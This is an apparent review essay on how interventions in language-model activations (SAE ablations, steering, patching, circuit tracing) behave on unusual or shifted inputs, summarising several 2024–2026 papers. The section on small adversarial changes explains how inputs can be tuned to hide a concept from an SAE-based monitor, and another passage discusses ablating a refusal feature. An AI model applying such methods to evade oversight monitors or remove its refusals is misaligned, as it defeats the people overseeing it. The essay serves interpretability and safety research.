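Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that interventions commonly push activations outside their normal range. If natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. They prove that swapping coordinates can produce points outside the natural range for almost any shape except a box aligned with the coordinates. They also measured departures for DAS, patching with the average difference between two classes, and SAE reconstructions. Replacing an activation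 with its SAE reconstruction may therefore push the network outside its normal range before the experimenter ablates anything.

Some departures from the normal range are harmless. The change may be in a direction that doesn't affect later layers, or those layers may respond only to whether a value is positive or negative, so an unusual size makes no difference. Other departures activate hidden pathways. In one small network, Grant and colleagues added the average difference between classes A and B to the two possible B activations. The network then classified both as A, one through a unit that some natural A inputs also use, but the other only through a unit that no natural input activates.

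A harmful departure may also have no visible effect at first. In an extended version of the network, a signal from the context can switch the answer to a third class, C. A signal of 0.9 is too weak to switch the answer for any natural activation, but it is strong enough after the edit. An experimenter who tested only contexts with weaker signals would miss the change.

Whether a departure from the normal range matters also depends on the claim. A hidden pathway undermines the claim that the network normally uses a feature in the way steering suggests, but not the claim that steering with the feature changes the output.

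Experimenters usually can't tell which route produced an effect. To create cases where the answer was known, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways to GPT-2 Small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. Switching the pathways off after an intervention showed whether its effect had depended on them.

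On a task that required choosing "he" or "she", two standard measures of distance from normal activity did worse than chance in all four models at distinguishing interventions that succeeded through a hidden pathway from genuine successes. The hidden-pathway interventions tended to be closer to normal activity. Liu and Chen suggest that a small shift in activity can change the decision through a hidden pathway, whereas the model's own mechanism often requires a larger one.

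Looking at later layers worked better. Liu and Chen reran each intervention while holding later MLP neurons within the ranges they have on natural prompts with the same answer. If much of the effect disappeared, the effect had depended on unusual activity. The test identified hidden pathways well when those pathways pushed neurons outside their normal ranges. It was much less reliable when a pathway spread its influence over 128 neurons that each stayed within its normal range, so that only their combination was unusual.

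Liu and Chen then applied the test to the unmodified models. At most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on out-of-range neurons. Directions trained without access to the main directions of natural variation were the exception. In Qwen, when only a few of those main directions were excluded, about 30% of the trained directions' successes on subject–verb agreement appeared to rely on out-of-range neurons.

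The low figure for standard interventions is reassuring about individual neurons, but in models with planted pathways, the test detected at most 2.6% of the cases in which only the combination was unusual. The low figure therefore provides almost no evidence about unusual combinations, which are the main concern when many features are active. Liu and Chen also used short template prompts and did not test SAE features.

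How an experimenter finds a direction also matters. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models whose planted pathways pushed neurons outside their normal ranges, 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on those pathways. SAE training doesn't reward a direction for changing the model's answers, so decoder directions should be less likely to rely on such pathways, but searching a large dictionary for the features with the strongest effects could bring back some of that risk.

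### Joint tests and gentler edits

Editing several features together usually moves an activation further than editing one, as it did in the steering-grid experiments. Liu and Chen cite earlier work in which the interactions measured by patching grew with the distance between the original and patched activations. The unusual activation may therefore partly cause an interaction found in a joint test. This is a particular concern for the large residual that Ma and colleagues found when they steered with 16 features together.

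But it also matters whether the resulting combination of features occurs naturally. In the example with A and B, removing both moves the activation further than removing B alone, but only removing both produces a natural combination. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's random directions controlled for the size of the distortion, but not for whether the resulting combination ever occurs. A further control could compare removing a group of features that normally appear and disappear together against removing an equally large group that doesn't.

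Smaller edits make effects easier to predict. Guo and colleagues found that when they scaled down the ablation of a group of features, the error in the gradient's prediction shrank roughly with the square of the edit's size, so halving the edit would cut the error to about a quarter. This fits Ma and colleagues' finding that the effects of smaller edits are usually more additive.

Small edits can miss joint necessity. In an OR response, where either input is enough, reducing both by 10% may not change the output. Only a large joint edit shows that the output depends on the pair. A small edit can also create combinations that ordinary text does not produce. If A and B are always equal in ordinary text, reducing B slightly while leaving A alone makes them unequal.

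Experimenters can also train an intervention to stay close to natural activity. On GPT-2, Liu and Chen penalised DAS for causing unusual activity in later layers. The share of successes on the pronoun task that relied mainly on visible planted pathways fell from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they barred DAS from the directions that carried the genuine signal, 92–100% of the remaining successes on that task still relied on the planted pathways, even with the penalty. Grant and colleagues used a similar penalty to bring patched activations closer to natural ones without losing accuracy, but they caution that this does not rule out hidden pathways.

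Patching whole activations from natural prompts avoids many artificial combinations at the edited site, and none of Liu and Chen's successful full patches in unmodified models relied heavily on out-of-range neurons. But a full patch changes every feature at once, so it can't test the specificity of one. Prompts on which feature A is active without feature B would provide better evidence. An experimenter could then set B to zero on other prompts and check whether later layers respond as they do when B is naturally absent. If no such prompts exist, ordinary text can support a claim about the pair, but not about either feature alone.

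## New inputs and new combinations of features

An activation can differ from those a network produced in training even when no experimenter has edited it. People write prompts in new formats, about new subjects, and sometimes to confuse the model, so a feature that passed every test on one set of prompts may fail on another.

Suppose ablating a refusal feature stops a chat model from refusing harmful requests in plain English, but changes nothing when the same requests are in verse. The SAE may wrongly assign the feature a value of zero when its direction is present in the activation. The SAE may assign the right value, but other features activated by verse may change the feature's effect in later layers. Or the model may refuse requests in verse through a mechanism that doesn't involve the feature.

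Three tests on the verse prompts can distinguish these explanations. In the first, the experimenter ablates the feature as usual, using the SAE's reading of its strength. In the second, the experimenter instead subtracts the amount the feature normally contributes on plain requests. The third repeats this subtraction with the other features set to their usual levels on plain requests.

| Test on the verse prompts | SAE misreads the activation | Other features change the effect | Model uses another mechanism |
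|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate using the SAE's reading | Still refuses | Still refuses | Still refuses |
| Subtract the usual contribution | Stops refusing | Still refuses | Still refuses |
| Subtract it with the usual background | Stops refusing | Stops refusing | Still refuses |

The table assumes that the feature's decoder direction is correct. If it isn't, all three tests may fail and wrongly suggest another mechanism. The experimenter can confirm another mechanism only by finding other components whose removal stops the refusals. The last test also relies on the SAE to identify the other features, and changing many of them at once can create an abnormal activation.

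### Pairs of features missing from training

In a compositional shift, familiar features appear in new combinations. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied such shifts in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, using artificial activations built from known features. Their smallest example stores three features in two dimensions, with at most two active at a time. The training data contain features 1 and 2 together and features 2 and 3 together, and the test data contain features 1 and 3 together. The task is to decide whether the strength of feature 1 is above 0.5.

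This boundary is linear in the features because it depends on a single strength, but it may not be linear in the activations. Suppose the three directions are 120 degrees apart, as in the earlier three-feature example. When features 1 and 2 are active, the activations on the boundary lie along a line parallel to feature 2's direction. When features 1 and 3 are active, they lie along a line parallel to feature 3's direction. The two lines meet at a corner, and a linear probe can match only one of them.

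To read feature 1 correctly on the first two pairs, a probe trained on them must respond to feature 1 with 1 and to feature 2 with 0. The three directions sum to zero, so the probe's responses to them must also sum to zero. Its response to feature 3 is therefore −1, and its output is always the strength of feature 1 minus the strength of feature 3.

This causes no errors in training, because features 1 and 3 are never active together. But if feature 1 has strength 0.9 and feature 3 has strength 0.6, the probe outputs 0.3 and wrongly classifies feature 1 as below 0.5. If both strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probe misses three-quarters of the cases in which feature 1 is above 0.5.

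No linear probe can read feature 2 perfectly, even in training, because it would have to ignore both other features. In their own example, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that the probes for features 1 and 3 worked on the training pairs but failed on the new one, while the probe for feature 2 was already inaccurate in training.

Each unit of an ordinary SAE encoder is a linear probe followed by a ReLU, so it can fail in the same way. If one unit reads feature 1 perfectly in training and another reads feature 3 perfectly, they will output 0.3 and 0 on the new pair instead of 0.9 and 0.6. Ablating the features with these values would remove a third of feature 1's contribution and none of feature 3's, so both features would look less important than they are.

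### Solving for the code on each input

The correct strengths can still be recovered. Strengths of 0.9, 0 and 0.6 produce the same activation as 1.0, 0.1 and 0.7, or any other set made by adding the same amount to all three. But only the first set has no negative strengths and at most two active features. A method that searches for a solution with these properties can find it even if features 1 and 3 were never active together in earlier examples.

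Sparse coding searches for a solution separately on each input. Given an activation y and a matrix W whose columns are the decoder directions, it finds the code h that minimises

½|y − Wh|² + λ Σ|hⱼ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, the second favours sparse codes, and λ sets the balance between them. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used FISTA, an algorithm that starts with every entry of h at zero. It adjusts the entries to reduce the error, sets the small ones back to zero, and repeats until the code settles. An SAE encoder replaces this search with one calculation, using weights it learned from the training data. This is much faster, but the weights can depend on which features occurred together in training. The resulting loss of accuracy is called the amortisation gap.

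The choice of recovery method matters more when a model stores many features. For a million concepts with 100 active at a time, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions, while linear recovery with some error allowed needs about 20,000. A typical transformer has about 4,096 dimensions, which is enough for nonlinear recovery but not for linear recovery.

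These figures are rough because they match formulas that give the rate of growth but leave out an unknown constant. With m features and k active, the formulas are k ln(m/k) for nonlinear recovery and (k²/ln k) ln(m/k) for linear recovery. In the researchers' simulations, nonlinear recovery began to work at about twice the value given by the first formula, which is about 1,840 dimensions in this example and still well below 4,096. But the theory also assumes that the directions are suitably random, and features with related meanings may cluster together.

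### The dictionary as the main fault

Solving for the code on each input works only if the dictionary is good. Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran tests on artificial datasets with 50 to 10,000 features, leaving some combinations of features out of training. When they gave FISTA the true directions, a classifier trained on its codes correctly classified about 97% of inputs with the new combinations, regardless of the number of features.

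When the method also had to learn the directions, its accuracy on new combinations was about 92% with up to 500 features, compared with 83% for a linear probe on the raw activations. With more features, it was less accurate than the probe. SAE codes had no consistent advantage over the probe at any problem size.

To find out whether the SAE's encoder or its dictionary caused the poor recovery of the true features, the researchers kept the learned decoder directions and replaced the encoder with FISTA. This barely improved recovery. Starting FISTA from the SAE's own code didn't help much either. The learned directions were substantially wrong, and a better search for the code cannot correct that.

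More data didn't solve the problem for SAEs. In one test, 100 features shared 47 dimensions, with 10 active at a time. The alternative method learns a dictionary by alternating between solving for codes and updating directions. With about 1,000 training examples, the correlation between the features it recovered and the true ones rose from about 0.5 to 0.98. The SAEs did not catch up, however many examples they had.

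The largest tests provide less evidence about new combinations in particular. At 5,000 features, the alternative method also learned poor directions, with a cosine similarity to the true ones of only about 0.25. At 10,000, its correlation with the true features was about 0.3. But it did almost as badly on familiar combinations as on new ones, so the main difficulty at this scale was finding the features.

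In tests of causal specificity, a wrong direction is worse than a wrong reading. If features 1 and 2 nearly always occur together, an SAE may learn one direction that blends them. On an input with features 1 and 3, ablating that direction subtracts some of feature 2's direction even though feature 2 is absent. Any side effects may then appear to come from feature 1.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also compared the methods on real activations from two small language models. They trained classifiers on eight text datasets, for tasks such as identifying a person's occupation or the language of a passage. The table gives average accuracy.

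| Model | Raw activations | SAE codes | Codes solved on each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.21% | 92.21% | 92.38% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.62% | 94.63% | 95.79% |

On Gemma, solving for each code beat the SAE on all eight datasets and raw activations on six. The method can therefore run on a dictionary of 16,384 features, but its advantage over raw activations is tiny, and the test texts were similar to the training texts. No public benchmark holds out known combinations of concepts in ordinary language, so the main failure in the simulations remains untested in language models.

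### When the main directions change

Other shifts change more than the pairing of features. Text from a new subject area can move much of the network's activity into different directions. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, measure this by comparing the r directions in which activations on new text are largest with the r main directions of the dictionary. If P_new and P_dict are the matrices that project onto these two sets of directions, then

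faithfulness gap = ‖P_new − P_dict‖

where the double bars mean the square root of the summed squares of the matrix's entries. Suppose the dictionary's main direction is one line and activations on new text all lie along another line 30 degrees away. Projecting them onto the old line loses 25% of their squared length, and the gap is about 0.71. Lim and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a larger gap puts both a higher floor and a higher ceiling on the avoidable part of this loss.

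The gap concerns only the dictionary's main directions. A dictionary with many more features than dimensions can usually represent any activation, so a large gap does not mean the dictionary lacks suitable directions, though it may have to use the wrong features to represent the activation.

The Geometry-Adaptive Explainer changes the decoder directions but not the encoder, so the same features activate with the same strengths. It first rotates the dictionary towards the main directions of the new text's activations, then refits the decoder to reconstruct those activations. This needs about 2,000 unlabelled activations and takes less than three seconds for GPT-2 Small or Pythia-1.4B.

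Lim and colleagues tested it on recent web pages, financial filings and prompts designed to make models state falsehoods. They used SAEs and transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. Their main causal score is the scaled drop in a logit when they remove the 32 most important features. The table gives results for a GPT-2 transcoder on the falsehood prompts.

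| Decoder | Faithfulness gap | Causal score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.63 | 0.74 |
| Rotated only | 0 | 0.44 |
| Refitted only | 5.88 | 0.85 |
| Rotated, then refitted | 1.59 | 0.96 |

Closing the gap completely gave the worst causal score, so the gap is a poor guide to whether features have the expected effects. Refitting accounted for most of the benefit, though rotating first helped. With the combined method, replacing the original activations with the reconstruction also changed prediction error by only 0.0014, down from 0.0473.

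The gains from refitting the decoder varied. On financial filings, the causal score of a Pythia-1.4B transcoder rose from 0.83 to 1.65. On Llama-3.1 8B, the largest model tested, a public SAE's score on the prompts designed to elicit falsehoods rose only from 0.789 to 0.794. Refitting might also help on ordinary text, so these gains do not measure how much damage the shift caused.

Removing 32 features together also shows little about the specificity of any one. The closest test used a single prompt on which GPT-2 should predict "American". Lim and colleagues compared three features' average direct contributions to 20 nationality words and 10 unrelated words. The total difference was −0.55 with the original directions and +1.39 with the adapted ones. This is a large improvement on one example. However, although the adapted features activate exactly as before, their directions differ from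 the ones researchers originally tested, so an old label may no longer describe the effect of ablating them.

### Rewording a prompt

Much smaller changes can also alter which features are active. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the context, format, punctuation or wording of 1,000 English prompts without changing the underlying request. They used 27 SAEs from eight language models, including versions of GPT-2, Gemma and Llama.

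For each type of change, they found the features whose activity changed most on average, then kept those that changed often and consistently in the same direction. With five versions of a prompt and thresholds of 80%, for example, a feature has to rise in at least four versions or fall in at least four. They recorded the average size of these features' changes and tested the same features on new versions.

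In all 27 SAEs, added context and format wrappers changed features more than local edits did. On new versions of the prompts, the chosen features moved in the predicted direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for features picked at random from the same pool of large changes. Much of the change is therefore systematic, and an experimenter could measure it in advance for a known type of rewording.

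Mei and Ma then tested whether the changes affected linear classifiers that used SAE features to judge the safety of prompts. Each feature's effect on a classifier's score is easy to calculate:

change in score = Σ weight of feature × change in its activity

A feature with a weight of 0.5 that changes by 3 moves the score by 1.5, while one with a weight of 2 that changes by 0.1 moves it by 0.2. On Gemma 3 4B, the features that changed consistently had an average effect of 0.240 on new versions, compared with 0.022 for other features with similar weights. On Llama-3.1 8B, the figures were 0.370 and 0.022.

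The effects of the selected features helped predict which prompts a classifier would repeatedly get wrong when they were reworded. Predictions based only on the classifier's confidence on the original prompt had an AUROC of 0.863 for Gemma and 0.901 for Llama, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Adding the feature effects raised these scores to 0.935 and 0.958.

The results show that prompts with the same meaning can provide different backgrounds for a causal test, which may help explain why Nourbakhsh and colleagues found that rewording a question could reverse a feature's effect. The experiment does not show that the features changed the language model's own behaviour, because the classifiers read the SAE codes directly. Nor does it show that the SAEs misrepresented the activations. It may be useful for a model to represent an irrelevant sentence or a format wrapper, even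 if neither should affect a safety judgement.

### Small adversarial changes

An attacker can search for small changes to an input that mislead the SAE as much as possible. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) treated this search as an optimisation problem in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*. In most scenarios they tested, tiny changes altered the concepts that the SAE appeared to detect without notably affecting the language model's activations.

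This could happen because of how an SAE selects features. Suppose an SAE keeps only the highest-scoring features, and the last one it keeps scores 1.00 while the next scores 0.99. Raising the lower score by 0.02 would replace the first feature with the second, so a very small change in the activation can change which features are active in the code.

When the SAE's feature activations change but the model's own activations and answers stay nearly the same, the error is in the encoder's reading of the model. An attacker might therefore hide a concept from a monitor that relies on SAE features while the model continues to process it. Li and colleagues conclude that SAE features may be unsuitable for monitoring and oversight without further denoising or other processing. Their result is weaker evidence about the features' causal effects, since an experimenter could still add or subtract a feature's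 direction without using the encoder.

### Circuits that keep working

Some mechanisms continue to work on altered prompts, even where researchers expected them to fail. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied the known circuit for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small. According to the usual explanation, the circuit finds the names in the sentence, rules out the one that appears twice and outputs the other. This method should fail if both names appear twice. The researchers tested this by adding a remark that Mary was happy before the part in which John gives someone a drink. The model still preferred "Mary" about 89% of the time.

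The researchers generated 200 prompts of each type. They measured how strongly the full model preferred the correct name, then ran the original circuit alone, replacing the paths outside it with average values. They also searched for a new circuit on each altered type of prompt. The figures are differences between the two names' logits.

| Appearances of the correct name | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit found for this type |
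|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit outperformed the model on the altered prompts because of how the researchers isolated it. In the isolated circuit, the heads that detect repeated names receive information only from the second "John". In the full model, they also receive information from the repeated "Mary", which weakens the correct answer. The circuit's high accuracy therefore didn't mean it explained what the model was doing.

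The new searches gave better evidence that the mechanism had carried over. They found all 26 attention heads from the original circuit and all 110 of its connections. The circuit needed 10 more connections for prompts with two appearances of the correct name, and 20 more for prompts with three. The same heads received additional inputs, which is closer to a change of background than to a different mechanism. However, the new circuits still fell short of the model's own preference by more than a fifth, and the altered prompts closely resembled the originals.

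Averaging over prompts can hide differences even when the prompts are very similar. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) traced the same task through SAE features and compared prompts beginning "When Mary and John" with ones beginning "When John and Mary". The features agreed well with the known attention heads, but the circuits for the two word orders, which earlier work had treated as one case, differed in some details.

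The choice of examples can also change the circuit that researchers find. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Méloux and colleagues in which paraphrasing the prompts led to markedly different circuits. The method in *Certified Circuits* is designed to keep only the components that do not depend on a few examples. It deletes each example with a fixed probability, runs an ordinary circuit search on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps a component only if, with high confidence, the search would select it in more than a fraction τ of such runs.

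If p is the probability of deleting an example, the method guarantees that its firm decisions to include or exclude a component will survive any r changes to the examples, where

r = ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p, rounded down

A change can add, remove or replace one example. For images, Anani and colleagues mainly used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives an r of only 1. The largest r they report is 59, which requires deleting about 99% of the examples in each run.

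The guarantee covers which components the method selects but not whether they work on unfamiliar inputs, which Anani and colleagues tested separately. They found circuits in GPT-2 Small using ordinary prompts, then ran the circuits alone on altered prompts. The table gives each circuit's best accuracy and the share of the model's connections it used.

| Task on altered prompts | Full model | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
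|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 98% | 99%, using 80% of connections | 100%, using 49% |
| Harder version | 79% | 85%, using 30% | 91%, using 30% |
| Number comparison | 100% | 100%, using 4% | 100%, using 0.8% |

Certification made two of these circuits much smaller, but the ordinary circuits also kept working. On the Mary-and-John task, both the certified and ordinary circuits performed best with far more connections on altered prompts than on familiar ones. The certified circuit's share of connections rose from 13% to 49%, which may mean that the model uses parts that matter less for the original task when it processes altered prompts.

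The gains were larger in image classifiers, but they are harder to interpret. On a set of difficult photographs, the full ResNet-101 network was right 7% of the time, its ordinary circuits 60% and its certified circuits 94%. Each circuit is specific to one class, such as crocodiles, and the researchers tested it only on images of that class, so a circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100%. A circuit that correctly classifies photographs the network gets wrong also cannot fully explain the network's answers to them.

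One way to test a circuit is to check whether it makes the same mistakes as the model. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) does this on the Mary-and-John task, using 60,000 prompts on which the model makes 640 errors. A circuit that always gave the correct name would agree with the model on almost 99% of these prompts without reproducing any of its errors. Agreement on the model's mistakes is therefore a much stricter test than overall agreement, especially on altered prompts that are difficult for the model.

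### Which causal claims carry over

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that many failures on new data are predictable because the original claims went beyond the evidence. They use Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. The lowest rung concerns association, such as whether a feature is active when a model refuses. The next concerns intervention, such as whether steering with the feature changes how often the model refuses. The highest concerns counterfactuals, such as whether a different activation would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it answered.

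Evidence for a claim at one level does not by itself support a claim at a higher level. Even evidence at the right level may fit several explanations equally well. If steering with a feature produces refusals, the edit works under the tested conditions, but the feature may not be the model's only refusal mechanism, and the edit may fail on new prompts designed to evade refusals.

Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to make the scope of a claim clear by stating the exact quantity they want to estimate, the interventions they allow, and the explanations they cannot distinguish with their evidence. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. They based this partly on verbs such as "encodes", which researchers may use loosely, so the figure doesn't mean that half the findings were wrong.

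Predicting an effect on new data requires an assumption about what stays the same. Suppose ablating feature A lowers the target logit by 2.0 when feature B is inactive and by 0.5 when B is active. If B is active on 20% of the test prompts, the average drop is 1.7. If B is active on 80% of new prompts and nothing else relevant has changed, the average drop should be 0.8. An experimenter can predict this from separate measurements with and without B, but not from the original average alone.

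This calculation is a simple example of transportability, the branch of causal theory about when an effect measured in one setting applies in another. The calculation works only if the effect in each background stays the same and the original tests included every relevant background. A new combination of features breaks the second condition. If another feature, C, becomes active with B for the first time, the effect in that background hasn't been measured, and changing the weights in the average cannot supply it. The experimenter has to test the new combination or assume something about how effects combine, such as that they add up.

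Joshi and colleagues also discuss what data a method needs to separate two concepts. If sentiment and topic always change together, even a method with strong mathematical guarantees may recover only their mixture. Separating them requires prompts on which one changes without the other, as is also true for features that always occur together.

One part of the argument is less convincing for neural networks than for medicine or economics. A researcher can answer some counterfactual questions directly by running the same prompt through a network with and without an edit, while a doctor cannot both treat and not treat the same patient at the same moment. Joshi and colleagues respond that the researcher must still specify what to hold fixed, and they list as an open question when such an experiment gives the right counterfactual.

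Neel Nanda and others favour a more pragmatic approach, judging a method by its success on tasks chosen to represent an ultimate goal. Researchers then don't have to prove that a feature is the model's true variable for a concept. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on such a task is informative about new situations only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the task and fail elsewhere. They accept that extensive testing can partly rule these out. Their own framework hasn't yet passed the corresponding test of predicting where particular interventions will fail before anyone tries them.
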